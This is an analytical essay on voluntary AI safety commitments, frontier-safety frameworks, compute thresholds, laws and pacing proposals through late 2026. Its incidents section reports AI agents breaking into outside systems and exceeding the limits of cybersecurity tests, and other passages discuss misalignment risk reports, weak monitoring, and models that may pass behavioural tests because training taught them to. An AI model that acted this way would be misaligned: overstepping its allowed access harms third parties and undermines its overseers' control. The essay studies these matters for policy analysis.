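Suppose a company builds a model that gives novices a lot of help, but a rival has already released one that is just as good. The new model crosses a threshold measured against the tools of 2021. Under Meta's wording, though, the company could argue that its model does not *uniquely* enable anything, because an attacker could use the rival's. That kind of threshold rises whenever another developer releases something dangerous. The argument has some logic, since withholding the second model would do little to stop an attacker. But if every company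 reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the limit for all of them.

The Seoul ministers had also relied on the word "meaningfully" without defining it. Companies were supposed to turn such general worries into something testable, but some repeated the word. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. METR found that xAI and Magic relied much more on numerical benchmarks. A benchmark score is easier to check, although an exact number can still be easy to meet.

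The frameworks scored poorly when independent researchers assessed them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the results ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that matched the best of its rivals on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or said exactly which capabilities would make it pause development.

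That last finding is compatible with METR's count of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, because the two groups were looking for different things. A company can promise in its framework to stop if risks become unacceptable, which counts as a condition, without describing the test result that would count as unacceptable risk.

Nuclear and aviation regulators had decades of accidents and operating data to learn from, so it may be unfair to expect AI companies to match their standards within two years. The 52 per cent figure is a fairer criticism, because it depends only on what other AI companies were already doing.

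Several companies also wrote in exceptions that the Seoul text does not contain. Google said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Meta promised to protect the most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable".

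### The record of the 2023 White House pledges

A published framework does not show whether the company follows it. The most systematic evidence on how well AI companies keep voluntary promises is about an older set, which the Biden administration obtained from seven companies in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated images and sound.

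In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledges' own wording. They then searched for public evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Ambiguous wording was a main cause of their disagreements about whether a company had kept its word.

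The average score was a little over 50 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13, though it had the least time.

Companies did worst at protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and the average was about 17 per cent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.) They did best on labelling AI-generated content, averaging 92 per cent, but half the companies had no image or audio models and so met those indicators without doing anything.

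The researchers counted only what companies had published, and just one of the eight commitments required publication, so a company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. Weight security is the hardest to judge this way, because a company describing its defences in full would help thieves. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to satisfy two of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

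A high score is also hard to interpret. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which anyone trying to sell a model would do anyway. The first seven signers averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect the pledges were closer to what the first group was already doing. Downs and colleagues raised the same doubt about high compliance with treaties.

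Some indicators were so broad that the researchers had to score them generously. The pledge to protect children, for example, does not specify what protection involves. Meta received the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The pledge's wording gives no way to weigh these facts against each other.

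The pledges' scope was also odd. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company could sign it and never build a model it covered. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best one. This brought in smaller developers but also extended promises about weight security to some companies that mostly used other people's models. The low security score may therefore partly reflect a promise that didn't suit those companies.

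### One threshold in use at Anthropic

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. The company promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It later added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which could leave people much less time to notice and correct problems.

Version 2.2 of the policy, in force when METR made its 2025 comparison, defined the higher of two such thresholds as roughly a doubling in the pace of progress. It measured progress by *effective compute*, the computing power used to train the world's most capable model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Doubling the pace would fit two years of that growth (35 × 35) into one, so the threshold was a roughly thousandfold increase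 in one year. It would be met if the company either observed or projected such an increase.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. In the company's view, if a careful developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe.

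Anthropic also said its thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. Its quick tests could no longer show that a model was too weak to help with a biological weapon, but they did not show that it was dangerous either. Longer laboratory trials might have settled the matter, but by the time the trials ended, more capable models were already out. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds regular public reports on risk and a published list of safety goals.

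METR's policy director, Chris Painter, welcomed the greater openness but warned in the same magazine that danger could now grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold with a duty to stop is meant to provide that moment. Anthropic's difficulty with its biology tests is a serious objection, because a threshold is not much use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. But the uncertainty could also have been a reason for caution, and the company chose the response that let it keep training.

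The revision is hard to reconcile with the wording of the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks stay too high. Anthropic could answer that the same text lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did. Both readings are defensible, and nobody has the authority to decide between them.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

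Five days earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which the company gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This doubling differs from the one in version 2.2 because METR measured performance on tasks and compared it with a more recent period.

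There is a good argument for acting on a forecast, because by the time a company can measure a doubling, much of the extra progress will already have happened, and safeguards take time to prepare. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way they can check a test result. They couldn't check much of the evidence either, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR also concluded that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

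Under Anthropic's original approach, a crossed threshold could have stopped training, but in November 2026 it did not commit the company to stop. Critics raised this within days. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build such AI first. The statement's organisers also cited the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signers by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

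Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for laws that would let the government block risky training at any frontier company. His request is consistent with the reason the company gave in February, since a law would bind its competitors too. But it does not address the complaint that Anthropic made a promise in 2023, when it already had competitors, and withdrew it as the danger came closer.

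The dispute depends largely on what a pause by one company would achieve. If rivals are only weeks behind, stopping would gain little time. If they are many months behind, or if a leading company's decision to stop would push governments into acting, it could achieve a lot. Neither side has shown which is true. Either way, the company kept its promise only until doing so looked likely to hurt its interests, as Canada did with its commitment to the Kyoto Protocol.

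### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-page agreement at a White House lunch. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Others call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred term for AI. The six participating companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

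The voluntary safety pact came after a summer of embarrassing incidents, with OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosing that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into other organisations' computer systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

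Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea for the pledge to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. He circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it.

The accord asks each company to do four things:

- adopt "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
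- give a team enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems or getting into them in other unintended ways;
- hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work;
- set up a committee of its board to review the results.

It contains no thresholds. A company that follows it will know more about its models but has not promised any particular action in response. Five of the six, counting xAI as part of SpaceX, had signed the Seoul commitments at the start, and Nvidia joined later. Those commitments at least require a company to say in advance what would make it stop.

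*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the lunch but did not sign. Both companies had signed in Seoul and published frameworks, and Microsoft went on to sign the more detailed Paris Call, so they probably did not stay out of such a general text because they feared precise duties.

The first version had no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them in full. The last column of the table shows what an outsider could verify.

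| Deadline | What each company will do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That a team exists, if the company announces it, but not how much power it has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
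| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet and check whether the company is complying | Whether the company reports a meeting |

The last promise is only an aim, like the return to 1990 emission levels in the climate convention. The auditors have a starting date but no deadline for finishing.

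LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines "binding" but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary, which fits the known facts better. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

All six companies accepted the added dates, which does not fit the prediction that signers leave when a vague agreement becomes more specific. But the deadlines are only for hiring people, holding meetings and writing documents, all of which a large company can afford. None requires a model to meet a safety standard. By early December no deadline had passed, so there was no record of whether the companies would meet them.

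Defenders see the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though it leaves questions open. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". The December deadlines give this view some support, because an official body returned to the companies within ten weeks and obtained dates.

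Critics object mainly to the companies checking themselves. In Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the computer scientist Robin Jia questions putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, wants legal liability and regulation. According to the same report, the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them. That makes the accord shallow by the definition used for treaties.

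The most specific objection, in Görgen's *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026), is that the auditors' reports go to a committee of each company's own board and not to any public authority. He points out that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had got into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. An auditor who reports only to the board would not necessarily shorten such a delay.

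Boards provide some check. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, and an auditor's written warning could count against the company in court if it ignored the warning and someone was harmed. But directors answer to shareholders, who also gain from faster releases, while the public bears much of the risk.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The next pledge was again written in general language. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises private discussions of international affairs, developed a text with them over the autumn and published ten principles on 4 December, the day after the White House released its deadlines.

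The rules described in Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) include "prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable". Under others, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. It is hard to imagine a company publicly rejecting any of these, or a test that would show it had broken one.

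It is unclear even who signed the principles. LaCasse, following the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from those companies and Amazon as participants who contributed to the text. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the document lists no signatories. George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said the company welcomed the principles, which is weaker than promising to follow them.

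The foundation says it wanted to set out values and limits that people could use to judge their choices when AI raises new dilemmas, not to prescribe a system of regulation. The King said the principles could never be the final word on such a fast-moving subject, and acknowledged that the talks had involved "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". Because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot tell which points the companies resisted or what they persuaded the others to leave out.

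Supporters of texts like this hope that they will affect reputations. If a company that praised the principles in front of a king later ignores them, journalists and campaigners can quote the principles against it. Thesis9 makes this argument but also notes that no body checks compliance. The argument works best for the more specific guidance under the ten headings. Under one passage, anyone affected by a very serious decision involving AI, for example in health care or the courts, should be able to appeal to a human. A patient or defendant could find out whether such an appeal existed, although the company that built the model might reply that providing one was the responsibility of the hospital or court.

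Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who heads an association for safe and ethical AI, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. The Dumfries text does little to change that. It sets no threshold or date and names no auditor, so it requires less of the companies than the frameworks most of them had already published after Seoul.

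## When does an AI commitment need operational detail?

General principles like those from Dumfries House are enough for some purposes. At Bletchley, the United States and China both warned of catastrophic harm without having to agree on how many deaths would be catastrophic. Neither that warning nor the international scientific report on AI safety required a government or company to give up anything valuable.

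A promise to hold back a profitable model likely needs operational detail. Vague wording tends to fail when compliance is expensive, when each party will act only if the others do, or when the parties could disagree about whether someone has broken the promise.

| Task | What general wording leaves out |
|---|---|
| Name a shared danger | Nothing essential |
| Fund research | The sum, if anyone has to plan around it |
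| Hold regular meetings | The dates, and someone to organise them |
| Report accidents | What counts as an accident, who hears about it and how soon |
| Delay a model that looks dangerous | Which models, which danger, how long and who decides |
| Slow the whole industry | A common measure of progress, and a way to check everyone's figures |

Governments have little reason to look for loopholes in a promise to meet or to fund research, because they usually benefit from keeping it. A company that will lose customers by delaying a model has a reason to look for them, and a phrase like "severe risk" leaves it room to conclude that a risk is serious but not severe.

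Vague wording can also keep companies from cooperating when they sincerely want to. Suppose two companies have each trained a powerful model. Both would like three more months of testing, but neither wants to wait alone. The table shows what each choice is worth to a company, in made-up units.

| | Its rival waits | Its rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| The company waits | 5 | −4 |
| The company releases | 3 | 0 |

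If the company thinks its rival has a 50 per cent chance of waiting, waiting is worth 0.5 on average and releasing is worth 1.5, so it releases. At 80 per cent, waiting is worth 3.2 and releasing 2.4, so it waits. Waiting becomes the better choice above two-thirds. A promise to "be careful" may not make either company that confident, but a promise to wait 90 days, with an auditor watching, might. The exact promise works only because both companies prefer waiting together to releasing first. If releasing first were worth 6, the promise would also need a penalty.

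### One sentence, eight decisions

A company could not apply the commitment "Do not deploy a model that poses severe risk" without making at least eight further decisions. The decisions below are invented examples and cover only one danger.

| Decision | One possible answer | What people could still argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | New general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Whether an updated model is new |
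| Which capability? | Helping novices to make a biological weapon | Whether help to experts is worse |
| Which test? | 200 novices attempt a harmless simulation, half of them with the model | How closely the simulation resembles the real task |
| Who runs it? | A government institute | How much access the institute needs |
| What result counts? | The model raises the success rate by 15 percentage points | How to treat an uncertain result |
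| Who is told? | The national regulator, within two days | Whether other governments should also know |
| What must stop? | Release, and all use inside the company except safety work | What counts as safety work |
| For how long? | Until the model passes a second test with better safeguards | Who approves the second test |

The test is a realistic one, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one much like it.

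Deciding which results exceed the limit is harder than picking a percentage. Suppose 10 of the 100 novices without the model succeed, and 20 of the 100 with it. The measured increase is 10 points, below the limit of 15, but with groups this small the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 20 points. A rule based on the best estimate would let the company release the model, while a rule based on the top of the range would not. Testing 1,000 people in each group would narrow the range to roughly 7–13 points, so both rules would allow release. But it would also take ten times as many volunteers, and Anthropic has already found that newer models can arrive before a long laboratory trial ends.

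A different problem with tests of other abilities is that they may be too easy for the model. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. A rule that allowed release only after a test had established an upper limit would have blocked the model, but a rule that required evidence of danger before blocking a release would not have.

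### Who decides that a model has crossed the line?

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much depends on who interprets the evidence. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a gap in one of its safeguards had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

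Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

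METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was "low" but disagreed about what justified that rating. The disagreement matters because a model's limited ability no longer offers protection once the company trains a more capable one. If a pledge required only that risk be "low", both would have said Anthropic was complying, even though METR had little confidence that the company would notice if it stopped complying.

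METR's access was also limited. Its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. A careful rule would still not give a company that power over its reviewers, but it would need another way to protect information that could help thieves or weapon-makers.

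A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), did produce a disagreement over a threshold. The evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it did not base the announcement on current models, so the disagreement remained unsettled. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had also changed two of its thresholds since its previous report, for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Revising a poor threshold is sensible, but here the company bound by the thresholds could also change them.

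Better auditors would only partly solve this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A model may also score well on tests of its behaviour because training taught it to pass them. If Cotra is right, governments could agree on every procedure in the worked rule and still lack a usable test for loss of control. Testing for biological weapons risk would be easier because there is at least a measurable task.

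### Counting operations instead

Lawmakers have mostly avoided these difficulties by using *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge explains why in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). A limit on dangerous abilities would be more direct, but developers often discover those abilities only after training or even releasing a model. They can estimate compute in advance, so a regulator can ask for a risk assessment before training starts. A compute threshold also spares small companies, since only a few firms can afford the largest training runs.

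The thresholds are easy to state. The European Union's AI Act puts a general-purpose model in its strictest class if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. California counts later training as well as the original run, so a company cannot stay under the limit by splitting training into stages.

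In December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that many of the models used "considerably less" and reports a clarification that the figure includes later training.

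A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be well inside the EU's strictest class but would not count as a frontier model in California. Its developer would still have general duties under Californian law if it had trained another model above California's threshold. But the developer would not have to publish the report required before a frontier model's release, even if the smaller model was more dangerous.

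The gap is likely to grow. Belfield expected the threshold to rise so that it would keep covering only a few models, and he warned that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the approach. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. In the third year it would fall below the European threshold too. Regulators would have to lower their thresholds to keep covering the same abilities, and would then also cover many models that nobody considers dangerous.

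This worries people who hope for a treaty. As backslashN points out, many proposed international agreements depend on inspectors finding large computing clusters, and a secret project that needed less compute would be easier to hide. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, is less pessimistic. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If the truly dangerous abilities still require very large training runs, inspectors would still have something to look for.

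The EU partly remedies this by letting the European Commission add a model to the strictest class if its abilities match those of models above the threshold. A company can also argue that its own model does not belong there. The threshold is therefore a presumption that officials can correct. Companies have less certainty, but regulators do not have to wait for new legislation each time training becomes more efficient.

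### What the law has filled in

The three laws answer several of the questions that voluntary pledges left open.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus any the Commission adds | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Which companies have the heaviest duties? | Any that put such a model on the EU market | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
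| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A *code of practice*, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, adds detail. For example, it turns "without undue delay" into deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. It lists four dangers that every signer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under the code, outside experts should also generally test the most capable models. Most leading Western developers signed the code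 in 2025, but Meta refused.

But none of these laws sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be. Under the European code, each company defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, and California requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds they choose themselves. Of the parts of the worked rule, lawmakers have mostly settled which models are covered, who is told and what the penalty is, but they have let companies decide which result counts, as the Seoul commitments did.

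California did make those frameworks enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. But it is easier for the state's lawyers to prove that a company broke a promise to stop at a 15-point increase than a promise to stop at "meaningful" help. The law may therefore encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks unless regulators or rivals press them to be specific. Canada's exact target under Kyoto had a similar drawback.

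The US government has gained early access to AI models under written terms that contain very little detail. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice.

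This arrangement shows that a vague agreement can still constrain a company if one side has the power to decide what it means. But the company cannot know in advance what would satisfy the government, and other countries cannot tell what the government checked. By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Some companies have asked for firmer rules. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI published its own proposal that month. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, found that the proposal was much more specific about overriding state laws than about measurement, thresholds or who would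 do the assessments. This is roughly what one would expect from a company drafting its own regulation, since precise wording on state laws would protect it while precise thresholds would constrain it.

### Who was in breach in the summer of 2026?

Several incidents in 2026 tested these pledges and laws. In each, AI agents acted outside the limits of a test or task and affected real people or organisations.

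| Incident | Who set up or ran the test | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | OpenAI | July |
| Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four cases | An outside partner built the tests | Three cases on 30 July, the fourth on 9 September |
| Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test | The UK's AI Security Institute | 4 August |
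| OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki | Not a security test | Early September |

It is hard to say who was responsible. In the four Anthropic cases, the tests were meant to run offline, but a set-up mistake gave them internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). One could blame the developer that trained the model, the partner that built the test, or both. Responsibility is even harder to assign in the British case. A government institute ran that test with internet access deliberately switched on, and the model took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That institute is the obvious candidate for the independent examiner in the worked rule, but its own test affected outsiders.

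The voluntary pledges do not help much. The Seoul commitments cover severe risks but let each company define them, so a company could say that a break-in with limited damage fell below its threshold. The White House accord calls for a team that can stop models from hacking into systems, but the companies signed it after these incidents. None of the governments' declarations assigns responsibility for a test that goes wrong.

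California's law was in force but probably didn't cover most of these incidents. Its list of critical incidents mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic damage, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in losses. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about almost every part of that definition. New York's law had not yet taken effect. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state frontier-AI laws described the incidents as "a warning shot" and called on the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

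The EU has gone furthest in asking whether anyone broke a law. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was first to report the story and raised the central legal question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test.

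The Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this puts the incidents out of the Commission's reach, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a simulation arguably became a real-world test once it reached somebody else's computers. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, so it had not found anyone in breach. Formal investigations may open in December or January.

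A detailed law has therefore not yet given a clear answer either. But unlike the pledges, it lets officials demand documents and threaten a fine, and it will eventually let courts interpret the exemption.

The incidents also strongly support exact reporting duties. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed the fourth case, which dated from January. The company found it in August and then searched about 481 million records. Moody (2026) points out in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI apparently knew about the wiki incident many months before the public did. A 72-hour reporting deadline would probably have brought that case to light sooner, if the law had counted it as an incident. But companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, so a good rule would also have to require them to look.

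### Proposals for slowing down

Alarm over the incidents and the speed of progress led to a new kind of proposal, for *pacing*, or deliberately limiting how fast AI improves. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). It asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one was needed. The signers did not have to agree on when a slowdown would be necessary, which no doubt made the statement easier to sign.

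In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government control over the general pace. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. According to the passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm.

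Under the speed limit, which is the most concrete part, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to develop the next one. This is meant to prevent a loop in which each model quickly builds a stronger successor before people have examined it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

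Anthropic's pledge is specific on some of the eight questions. It sets the wait at 14 days and specifies what must stop, namely "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". It is weaker on when the wait begins, because a company that trains a model in stages could use an intermediate version before declaring training finished. It also covers only a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and Anthropic would have to judge for itself whether a model does.

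Critics mostly object that the wait is too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the wait in a model of AI progress developed by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had hoped for a year or two. The effect is small because researchers keep working during the wait with their previous best AI model, which is only slightly weaker. These estimates depend on one forecasting model, and nobody has observed the process it describes, but the mechanism is plausible.

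The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar point in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes for the sake of argument that only six more generations of models separate a self-improving AI from a dangerous level of ability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. He thinks the only safe course is to stop. Amodei might reply that a small rule that works can be strengthened later, as the Montreal Protocol's limits were, though those limits bound every major producer.

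Another approach would limit how companies use their computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean propose that companies regularly publish how they divide it and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then cap the share used to improve capabilities. In their example, a company that starts at 64 per cent would have to move much of its computing power to serving customers or to safety research. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration by about a year, which they consider too short to solve the problem but long enough to negotiate something more durable.

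A cap on capabilities research needs a definition that a company cannot evade by renaming its projects. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still slows progress when companies try to get around it, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities research would meet both conditions, but it would also restrict safety work. As a compromise, they allow exceptions but count doubtful cases as capabilities research. Such a cap would be harder to evade than a promise to "prioritise safety", though an auditor would need to know a great deal about a company's work to apply it.

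Pachocki has suggested measuring the models instead. Before a model is trained to act as an assistant, it is trained to predict text, and its *perplexity* measures how uncertain those predictions are. A perplexity of 8 means, roughly, that predicting the next word is as uncertain as choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity indicates a better model. Under this proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces passages in which Pachocki presents the measure as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

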